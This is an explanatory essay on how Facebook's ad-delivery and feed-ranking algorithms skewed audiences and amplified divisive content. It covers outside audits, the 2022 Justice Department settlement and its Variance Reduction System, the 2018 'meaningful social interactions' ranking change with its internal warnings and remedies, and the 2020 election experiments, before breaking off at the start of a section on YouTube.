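Small differences in predicted click rates can produce large differences in who sees an ad. Suppose a sawmill advertises jobs and bids $2 a click. The model predicts that 1.2 per cent of men and 0.8 per cent of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 2.4 cents in an auction to reach a man and 1.6 cents in an auction to reach a woman. If the best rival ad is equally likely to be worth anything from 1 to 3 cents, the sawmill wins 70 per cent of the auctions for men and 30 per cent of those for women. If equal numbers of men and women are online, the ad's audience is 70 per cent male, although the model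 predicts that men are only one and a half times as likely to click.

Competition from advertisers selling other things can skew an ad's audience even when the predictions are equal. Suppose the sawmill's ad is worth 2 cents for everyone, but other advertisers compete harder for women, so the best rival ad for a woman is worth between 1.5 and 3.5 cents. The sawmill now wins half the auctions for men and a quarter of those for women, so two-thirds of its audience is male. If it raises its bid by half, the male share falls to 57 per cent.

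### Pictures that only software could see

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues found both effects on Facebook. They ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50 and changed nothing else. Audiences were more than 55 per cent male for the cheapest campaigns and less than 45 per cent male for the most expensive.

To isolate the effect of content, the researchers ran ads in pairs, at the same time and with the same budget and targeting. Both ads in a pair faced the same competition and the same mix of people online, so any difference between their audiences had to come from how the platform treated their content. On average, the audience for a bodybuilding ad was more than 75 per cent male, and the audience for a cosmetics ad was more than 90 per cent female. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the researchers swapped the two pictures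 after six and a half hours, the audiences reversed within an hour, while men's and women's click rates hardly changed.

That speed suggested that Facebook's software was classifying the pictures itself instead of waiting to see who responded. To check, Ali and colleagues took five pictures likely to appeal to men and five likely to appeal to women, and made them 98 per cent transparent. People saw a white square, but the file still contained the whole picture. When the ads were aimed at all American users, the "male" squares reached an audience about 58 per cent male and the "female" ones an audience about 44 per cent male. Each transparent picture reached much the same mix of people as its visible version. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so the skew must have begun with an automated prediction.

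This experiment clearly demonstrates emergent harm. The advertisers wanted a balanced audience, and nothing suggests that anyone at Facebook decided who should see a white square. But people there did decide to favour ads with high predicted response, and to use software to assess pictures for that purpose.

### Lumberjacks, cashiers and cheap houses

A skewed audience for cosmetics is probably harmless, but American law treats jobs, housing and credit differently. The researchers next advertised eleven kinds of job, using five pictures for each. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so they used North Carolina's public voter records, which list names, addresses and race. They uploaded a list of white voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham and Black voters from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook reports which television market an ad's viewers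 live in, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. About a tenth of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas, so the researchers could not infer those viewers' race.

The job ads all had the same target audience, budget and timing, but they reached different groups of people. The audience for lumber jobs was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 per cent female, and the audience for taxi driver jobs was 75 per cent Black.

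Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad twice, the second time on a list with the races switched between areas, so that local demand for luxury flats would not be mistaken for a racial difference. The audience was about 27 per cent white for luxury rental ads and about 49 per cent white for ads for cheap houses to buy. A control ad that linked to Google had an audience much like that of the luxury rental ads. An audience about 73 per cent Black was therefore normal for this list, and the ads for cheap houses were the unusual ones. An auditor who measured only how far each audience was from an even split would have wrongly flagged the luxury rental ads.

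Ali and colleagues note that they measured only their own ads and cannot generalize their results to all lumberjack job ads. They also distinguish skew from discrimination, which is a legal conclusion.

### Two employers, one job

Facebook could argue that more men than women may be qualified to fell trees, and that its system merely found the likely applicants. Title VII, the US law on employment discrimination, lets employers advertise on the basis of *bona fide occupational qualifications*, meaning requirements necessary to do the job. It is unclear whether the law applies to advertising platforms, but if it does, a platform could defend a skewed audience by arguing that it reflects who is qualified.

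Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed a test to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation. They paired real vacancies that required similar qualifications at companies whose workforces differed in gender makeup. Domino's and Instacart both hire delivery drivers, but 98 per cent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. If Facebook shows the Instacart vacancy to relatively more women, it is reproducing the gender split in the companies' existing workforces. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

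The researchers ran each pair of ads three times in February 2021, asking the platform to find people likely to apply. In all nine runs, Facebook's delivery was skewed by sex in the same direction as the existing workforce. The same test on LinkedIn found no significant skew in eight runs and a slight skew in the opposite direction in the ninth. LinkedIn also scores ads by predicted performance, so the comparison suggests that an optimised ad system need not behave as Facebook's does. But the LinkedIn test was weaker, because it involved fewer people and LinkedIn withheld the location of roughly a third or more of them, which the researchers needed to infer their sex.

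Facebook could also blame the employer for the skew, because the employer had asked for likely applicants. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook ads with the objective of reaching as many people as possible, which does not imply a request for a male audience. The gaps shrank, but seven of nine runs still showed a significant skew.

Outside researchers did not need access to Facebook's models to find any of this. The 2021 audit cost nearly $5,000, mostly spent on ads, and used only what an ordinary advertiser can see. In 2024, the same three researchers found evidence of racial bias in the delivery of ads for universities.

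### What Facebook knew after 2019

In August 2018, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) complained about Facebook's targeting tools and its delivery of housing ads. In March 2019, HUD formally charged the company with discrimination. Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" that the company's delivery system played a role. In other litigation, Facebook had argued that advertisers are "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads."

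Ali and colleagues published the first version of their paper days after the charge. Facebook read it and asked them to relabel some charts "Estimated fraction of white users", according to the paper's list of corrections. By the end of 2019 Facebook had limited the targeting options for housing ads as part of a settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. Those limits did not address delivery, and they may have increased its influence, since an advertiser who cannot narrow an audience leaves more of the choice of who sees the ad to the platform.

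Facebook therefore probably foresaw the skew that Imana and colleagues measured in 2021. It had a formal accusation, a public experiment showing how the skew arose, and almost two years to repeat that experiment with far better data. In 2019 it could still have read the paper without accepting it, and believed that qualifications explained the results for job ads. That excuse was always weak for housing ads, because an advertiser has no reason to want applicants of a particular race, and after 2021 it was weak for job ads too. There is still no evidence from inside the company. An email showing that staff had confirmed the skew and left it alone would settle whether Facebook foresaw the harm, while a sincere but mistaken internal study would suggest negligence.

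None of this makes the harm intentional. Nobody has shown that Facebook wanted women to miss job ads for Domino's, and if women had seen the ads and clicked on them as often as men did, Facebook would presumably have lost nothing it valued.

### The claims in the government's lawsuit

The Justice Department took over HUD's case and sued Meta on 21 June 2022. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the three practices at issue in the suit. Meta let advertisers choose audiences by protected characteristics. It offered a tool, first called Lookalike Audience and later Special Ad Audience, that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers. Its delivery system also relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who in the chosen audience would see an ad.

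The department made two kinds of claim under the Fair Housing Act. One, *disparate treatment*, means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and it requires intent. The government alleged only that Meta intentionally classified users by these characteristics and designed algorithms that relied on them. It did not need to allege that Meta wanted Black families to miss housing ads. The claim would still have depended on what was inside the models. Classification by race would have been especially hard to prove if Meta did not record race, and by 2024, according to its outside reviewer, the company kept neither reported nor inferred race in its user database. A model can still sort people by race through other data, as Netflix's could from viewing habits, but it is much less clear that its designers then "classify" anyone by race.

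Under the doctrine of *disparate impact*, a practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group, even if nobody intended that. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers such claims. A defendant can justify the disparity by showing that the practice serves a legitimate purpose, unless the plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory practice would serve it as well. No court applied these tests to Meta, which settled on the day the government sued and denied all wrongdoing.

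Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a *Variance Reduction System* (VRS) to correct how those ads were delivered. The two sides had until December to agree on numerical targets. If they failed, the agreement would lapse and the government could go back to court.

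### A limit on the gap

In the agreement, "variance" means how much the mix of groups among an ad's *impressions* differs from the mix in the audience the advertiser chose, not the usual statistical measure. An impression is one showing of the ad to one user. In the audience mix, each user is weighted by how many ads of any kind they saw in the past thirty days. The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's shares in the two mixes.

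| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the eligible audience | 20% | 15% | 60% | 5% |
| Share of the ad's impressions | 12% | 13% | 71% | 4% |
| Difference | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

In this invented case the differences add up to 22 points, so the variance is 11 per cent. This means that 11 in every 100 impressions would have to move to other groups for the two mixes to match. The comparison starts from the advertiser's chosen audience, so it measures only the skew that delivery adds, and an advertiser who picks a mostly white suburb can still have a variance of zero.

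Users report their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surname and postal area, adding random noise to protect privacy. While a housing ad runs, the Variance Reduction System repeatedly measures the variance and raises or lowers the ad's bids to reduce it. The model that makes these adjustments receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's sex or race, and learns which adjustments tend to help. This can work only if the summary contains information about sex and race.

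In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out targets for how many housing ads had to stay within a variance of 10 per cent and how many within 5 per cent. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. The last column of the table shows the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Ads within the limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, mid-2024 |
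|---|---|---|---|---|
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
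| Race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Once these limits were in force, Meta's compliance no longer depended on its intentions or knowledge. Two conditions made that possible. The law already recognised a discriminatory effect as a wrong, so the government could bargain for a limit on the effect itself. The effect was also easy to count, because Meta records every impression and the law specifies which groups to compare. Few of the other harms that people attribute to feeds meet both conditions. The threat of a trial, which would have included the claim of intent, also helped. A company can therefore be bound to a numerical limit without proof of intent, but Meta might not have agreed to one if intent had never been alleged.

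The penalty for missing a target was mild. After one failure, Meta had to explain the cause and propose a remedy. The dispute procedure could begin only after two failures in a row, and the two sides then had to talk for at least sixty days before the government could go to the judge.

### Checking the arithmetic

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked compliance every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department approved it. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023) announced that the company had passed its first review. Guidehouse then verified compliance for the next four months and for later periods.

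Guidehouse recalculated the mid-2024 figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the totals. Guidehouse also ran invented data through Meta's method and found that the results were sensitive to how confident an estimate of race must be before it counts. It accepted Meta's cut-off of 50 per cent because that is standard practice. It also calculated that undersized samples and missing impressions could not account for the margin by which Meta beat its targets.

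Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer, Guidehouse, ran no test ads, received no information on costs and had no privileged access to internal data. The U.S. Department of Justice agreement formally allowed Guidehouse to request anything necessary to verify the targets, and a judge could settle a dispute over access. But Guidehouse had no reason to ask about matters the targets left out.

### What the target left out

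The targets are based on impressions and don't account for how many different people see an ad. Upturn (2025), an advocacy group whose staff had worked on the 2019 study, gives the example of an ad that has zero variance even though it was shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman.

The targets also count every ad above the minimum size equally, regardless of its number of impressions. The race target lets 19 per cent of ads exceed the 10 per cent limit. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, Imana and colleagues show that if a platform exempted the largest 19 per cent, nearly 79 per cent of all impressions would escape correction. They do not show that Meta did this, and nobody could tell from the published percentages whether it had.

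To test the VRS, the researchers bought each ad twice, labelling only one copy as housing. The ads were for other things, such as golf, hair products, universities and insurance, because Meta may reject an unlabelled housing ad. In all 18 pairs designed to measure race, the variance was above 10 per cent for the unlabelled copy and below it for the labelled one. These figures slightly overstate how well the system works, because the researchers could not see the true mix of the eligible audience. They estimated it from the average of the labelled ads, which were bound to be close to their own average. Still, labelling made the audiences for golf and hair product ads much more similar, which is what the system is meant to do.

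Across 36 pairs, the labelled copy reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12.02 per cent more. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the VRS from that of anything else Meta may do to ads with a housing label, and the two copies went to different, though similar, sets of people. But the advertiser's budget was the same for both copies, so Meta did not absorb the cost of whatever the label triggered.

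Splitting an ad's budget by race and sex seems to be cheaper than using the VRS. The researchers divided $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the large majority of tests, every group saw more of the ad than under the VRS. Meta could do the same for advertisers, but it would have to sort people openly by race and sex, which the settlement stopped housing advertisers from doing.

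Meta had promised to extend the VRS voluntarily to job and credit ads. Across three audiences, Black users made up 60 to 65 per cent of those shown the hair product ad when it was unlabelled, 55 to 60 per cent when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 43 or 44 per cent when it was labelled as housing. The test was small and used only one ad, but it suggests that Meta corrected the skew much less where it had no binding target. By then Meta had spent about two years correcting this kind of skew in housing ads. It had reason to expect the same in job and credit ads, so any that remained there was a foreseen harm on any reasonable reading.

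### After June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the VRS would keep running. The last review listed on the department's page about the case is Guidehouse's fifth, revised in December 2024. Meta's duty to meet the targets and the government's promise not to sue over the same practices lasted only as long as the agreement. The government had given up only the claims it held by June 2022, so it could in principle bring a new case about later ads.

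The federal government has become much less likely to act against discrimination on the basis of its effects. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability and to review existing court settlements based on it. An executive order cannot repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, and tenants, civil rights groups and states can still sue. But the Meta agreement was a contract with the federal government, and nobody else could enforce it.

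A government that gives up claims about discriminatory effects must prove disparate treatment, which depends on what Meta's models contain and why people built them that way. Paired ads reveal little about either. The disparate treatment theory could even threaten the remedy, because the VRS measures an ad's audience by race and changes bids in response, and an official hostile to such corrections might call that discrimination. Private plaintiffs can still bring claims about effects, but they would have to prove their case in court to win what the government obtained by negotiation.

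## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: a side effect the company was told about

Outsiders could measure the skew in Facebook's advertising, but they never saw what its staff knew about it. There is much more internal evidence about the main feed. In 2021 Frances Haugen's lawyers gave Congress internal documents covering one change to the ranking formula, from its design to its partial repair, and journalists soon obtained them.

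### Two reasons for the change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that News Feed, its main feed, would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the company would predict which posts people might want to discuss with friends and show those higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article "prompting lots of discussion". The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, justified the change by citing research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people than interaction. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

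The company also had a less public reason for the change, which was that staff feared users might eventually leave. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff studied the decline but, as a data scientist later admitted, "never really figured out why".

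Both reasons may have been sincere. In a training video, an employee said there was an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. If that was right, a measure of meaningful interaction would serve both the users and the business.

### Thirty points for a comment

According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN account of the documents, Facebook had little more than a month to choose the weights. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected how well each kind of feedback kept people posting.

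A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare with no added text earned five. A "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30, and a comment of roughly five words counted as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Take a birthday photograph and an attack on a politician, and suppose that 1,000 people see each.

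| | Likes (1 point) | Reactions (5) | Plain reshares (5) | Significant comments (30) | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday photograph | 80 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 160 |
| Political attack | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 710 |

The photograph gets 86 responses and the attack 50, but the attack scores more than four times as many points. The attack would still score higher, by 213 to 160, if every response to it came from a stranger and friends' responses to the photograph counted in full. A five-word insult from a stranger counted as much as nine likes from friends. Facebook ranked posts by predicted responses, which would follow much the same pattern.

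This arithmetic does not distinguish an argument from a conversation. Metz quotes Jenna Burrell, of the research organisation Data & Society, who noted that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts and comments. Staff had measured which feedback people valued in general and assumed that a comment was good feedback.

### What staff heard, and when

In 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that, even before MSI, an employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. A colleague replied, "It's possible." The exchange shows that someone had thought of the risk, but hardly that the company expected it to happen.

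In summer 2018, Facebook's surveys found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that MSI ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed article about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Peretti had lost traffic, so he had an interest in blaming the formula. But in November a Facebook researcher checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks on their links. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this to their audience's detriment.

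In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that European political parties had complained to the company about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had raised the negative share of their posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain said that harsh attacks got the most engagement. Politicians can find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own tone, and the Catalan crisis of 2017 was another reason for Spanish politics to turn nastier. But the parties were admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

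In 2019 Facebook's own data scientists also found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on posts with misinformation, toxic political content and low-quality news. By then the company had the publishers' complaint, an internal study, the parties' reports and its own measurements. The harm was probably emergent at launch, but it was foreseen from the spring of 2019 at the latest, because staff had described the formula's effects to managers, who kept using it.

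### Remedies adopted, delayed and refused

Staff proposed several fixes. Merrill and Oremus describe the ones involving the angry reaction, and Hagey and Horwitz describe the ones involving *downstream MSI*, a boost for posts likely to draw comments or shares as they passed along a chain of reshares.

| Date | Proposal | Decision | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions | Adopted, though where and how is unclear | Angry reactions clustered on bad posts |
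| Second half of 2019 | Lower the weight of angry and some other reactions worldwide | Cancelled at the last minute | Caution about treating emotions differently |
| Spring 2020 | Remove the downstream boost from political and health posts | Adopted | Early tests reduced false content |
| April 2020 | Remove it more widely | Refused | Possible loss of MSI |
| September 2020 | Give angry reactions no weight | Adopted | Users disliked receiving them |

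Anna Stepanov, who led the team behind the wider downstream proposal, wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

The weight of the angry reaction fell from five to four in 2018, then to one and a half in 2020, and to zero that September. According to Metz, the team consulted communications staff before the last step on whether zero or half a point would be "more externally defendable".

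When the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. At about the same time, the company raised "love" and "sad" to two points and stopped counting one-character comments, so those changes may have contributed to the effect. The ranking still rewarded posts that started quarrels. Without points for angry reactions, the score of the attack in the example falls only from 710 to 635, because most of its points come from comments.

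The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more influence on the feed. That is true of the feed as a whole, but a ranking compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on the worst ones. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* makes the better objection that engineers had to give new signals some weight before anyone knew the right one. That is a much better excuse for the weight chosen in 2017 than for the cancellation in 2019.

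Some failures were clearly unintended. Facebook demoted many suspect posts by halving their scores, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts reached a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved.

### Facebook's answer

Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* that it was "just plain false" that the company systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that reporters had picked quotations from leaked documents and presented complex questions as if each had one right answer. In his view, some of the researchers' ideas were worth pursuing, while others had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. He also considered research on the effects of social media unsettled.

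In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg cited the 2018 change as evidence of good faith. He said Facebook had shown fewer viral videos, knowing that people would spend less time there, because research suggested that this was better for them. He called it "deeply illogical" to say that the company promotes anger for profit, since advertisers do not want their ads beside angry content. He also asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would pay for so much of it, and why polarization was rising in the United States while it was flat or falling in many other countries with equally heavy social media use. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021) reported that Zuckerberg described "a coordinated effort" to use the leaks selectively on an earnings call later that month.

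Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that no ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and that many of these had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to catch them. A spokeswoman told CNN that MSI had not been a "sea change", that Facebook had run three tests before launch, and that it kept refining the formula. Another, Dani Lever, told the Washington Post that the company was still working to reduce content that draws a disproportionate number of angry reactions. In Facebook's *You and the Algorithm* (2021), published before the leaks, Clegg had also disputed the assumption that people have lost control to algorithms, a position close to the demand explanation.

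Zuckerberg's argument about time is weaker than it looks. Hagey and Horwitz confirm that time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. But tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that even listed revenue and time spent looking at the feed among the measures that had risen. Facebook may have cared about users' well-being, but giving up passive viewing to stop people from leaving wasn't much of a sacrifice. His point about advertisers is stronger because it shows that Facebook had a reason to dislike the anger, but it doesn't show that this reason outweighed the company's interest in the comments.

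### The 2020 election experiments

Before the leaks, Meta had agreed to work with outside academics on experiments during the 2020 US election. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) sets out the terms. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the lead academics had final say over the papers' content.

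*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved randomly chosen volunteers to a newest-first feed and left the others on the standard ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023). The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

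The change of feed on Facebook greatly changed what people saw. Posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 68.8 per cent, and political content rose by 15.2 per cent. Uncivil posts, 3.2 per cent of the feed, fell by 43 per cent. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. The ranking of late 2020 therefore seems to have held back unreliable sources while promoting incivility, the effect the parties had complained of.

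The new feed had no statistically significant effect on people's views on issues, hostility towards the other party, political knowledge or other main attitudes. The samples were large enough to detect average differences in hostility towards the other party as small as about 0.03 standard deviations.

Two companion experiments gave similar results. Removing reshared posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent and political news by more than half. People knew less about the news as a result, because reshares also carry plenty of reliable reporting, but their attitudes did not detectably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that reducing posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

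### A safer feed than usual

Facebook did not use its ordinary ranking throughout the experiment by Guess and colleagues. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Using a separate set of Meta data, the paper found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent after election day. A reader of the experiment might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation as well as its emergency ranking did.

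Guess and colleagues found that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. If the emergency measures lowered that share by 24 per cent for the whole period and did not affect the newest-first feed, a rough calculation puts the ordinary ranking's advantage at about 22 per cent, nearly half the measured figure having come from the measures. The true correction could be smaller, since the experiment began weeks before the election and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently. It could also be larger, because a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

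*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers who ran the experiment stand by their methods and results. They also point out that they had warned against conclusions as simple as Meta's. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science*, the journal that published the paper, conceded in an editorial that the emergency measures may have affected the paper's conclusions.

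Correcting for the measures would be difficult even now. Jackson, who investigated social media companies for the House committee on the January 6 attack, helped write a leaked memo that describes only 12 of the 63. Facebook withdrew several of those 12 in late November or December and restored them after the attack on the Capitol. *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same project, found that misinformation spread far less during periods of strict moderation. Its academic authors asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them.

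The experiment would have a further limitation even if Facebook had changed nothing while it ran. The harm that parties reported in 2019 came from a change in what people wrote, and a volunteer with a newest-first feed in October 2020 still read posts by party staff who had spent two years learning what the ranking rewarded. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of Guess and colleagues. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomised trials are better suited to measuring effects on separate individuals than effects on a whole society. The experiments are good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics, but they can't settle whether the 2018 formula made politics nastier for everyone.

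### Profit or uncertainty

Haugen told the Senate that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but had put "astronomical profits before people", as Entrepreneur reported. On this reading, the company learned that its formula rewarded outrage and kept it because outrage brought comments and visits. The April 2020 refusal supports her account, because staff had a remedy that had worked on political and health posts, and the recorded objection to extending it was that interactions would fall.

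Facebook fixed other problems faster, which also supports her. In April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it had adopted a different mix, with more video, in 11 countries. After the parties' warnings of April 2019, Facebook made no comparable change to the formula for about a year. Some of that delay may reflect poorer evidence, however, because an A/B test can clearly show a loss of users but not a coarser political debate.

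The other reading is that managers faced real doubt and difficult trade-offs. Some staff argued that anger is a normal human emotion and can be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in a research review that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that those who see a lot of it mostly seek it out. The removal of reshares in 2020 shows that a remedy for misinformation can also leave people knowing less. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, said that the company had hoped to bring people together but did not understand how the change might backfire on such a complex platform.

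In 2019 Facebook cancelled a proposal to cut the weight its ranking gave to angry reactions, and profit explains that decision poorly. When the company later made the cut, activity did not fall, so it had been keeping a harmful weight that earned it nothing measurable. The recorded reason for the delay was reluctance to rank emotions. The date of the first proper test would help most in judging the decision. If managers already had a result like the later one when they cancelled the proposal, they had no loss of activity to weigh against the harm. If nobody had run the test, they rejected the cut without finding out whether it would reduce activity, which looks more like negligence about the remedy than greed.

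The decisive evidence on the downstream boost would be a test of the wider change that measured false content, user satisfaction and visits together. If it showed much less false content, equally satisfied users and slightly fewer visits, a subsequent refusal to make the change would be hard to explain except by profit. If satisfaction dropped because people missed posts they valued, there would have been a real trade-off between reducing false content and serving users. The phrase "MSI impact" alone cannot show which concern drove the decision, because MSI was supposed to measure both what was good for users and what kept them active. A memo that defined a "material" loss and how much less misinformation would justify one would show whether managers were weighing misinformation against interactions or protecting interactions regardless.

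Even on the harsher reading the harm was foreseen, not intended, since nothing published suggests that Facebook preferred angry comments to polite ones.

### Tests that only the company can run

An outside auditor in 2019 could have counted angry posts near the top of feeds, but a claim about trade-offs depends on knowing what an alternative ranking would have sacrificed. Facebook could learn this by running an A/B test on a single weight, while outsiders usually cannot find it out. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists documents that include a trial of limits on how far reshares travel and a survey of users whom the company had deliberately kept off its newer ranking. Outsiders can run some experiments without permission, as researchers showed on X in 2024 by filtering hostile posts out of 1,256 volunteers' feeds, but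 they cannot retrieve a test that a company ran and shelved years earlier.

Tests and memos also create evidence of what a company knew. In October 2021, Zuckerberg warned, mainly about the leaked studies of teenagers, that companies attacked for their research would learn that "it's safer not to look at all". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his reasoning is sound.

Suppose a company thinks there is a one in four chance that a feature does serious harm. A study would cost $1 million, a repair $20 million and a lost lawsuit $100 million. If the company is liable only for harm it knows about, skipping the study costs nothing. Doing the study costs $6 million on average, which is the price of the study plus a quarter of the price of the repair. Under a negligence rule, skipping the study costs on average a quarter of $100 million multiplied by the chance that a court finds the company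 should have done it. The study is cheaper once that chance exceeds 24 per cent.

Under a knowledge rule, platforms would still run the A/B tests their business needs, but they would be more likely to give up studies with no commercial use, such as interviews with political parties, and frank memos about the results. The weakness of the negligence rule is that a court judges what a competent company would have done partly by what other companies do. Zuckerberg remarked that others seemed to have already decided not to do this kind of research. If he was right, each company that stops makes it easier for the rest to argue that such research was never normal practice.

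## YouTube and extreme videos: the algorithm or the audience?

Facebook's leaked documents show what staff knew about the company's ranking formula. Researchers who study YouTube have had no comparable leak, so they have used viewers' comments, browsing records and automated accounts. Much of what they found favours the view that audience demand, rather than the algorithm, explains why people watch extreme videos.

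### The rabbit hole and the changes of 2019

In 2012 YouTube switched its ranking from clicks to watch time, which gave it a new reason to favour anything people kept watching. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that this led viewers to extremes, and that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She wrote that it recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Donald Trump's rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging.

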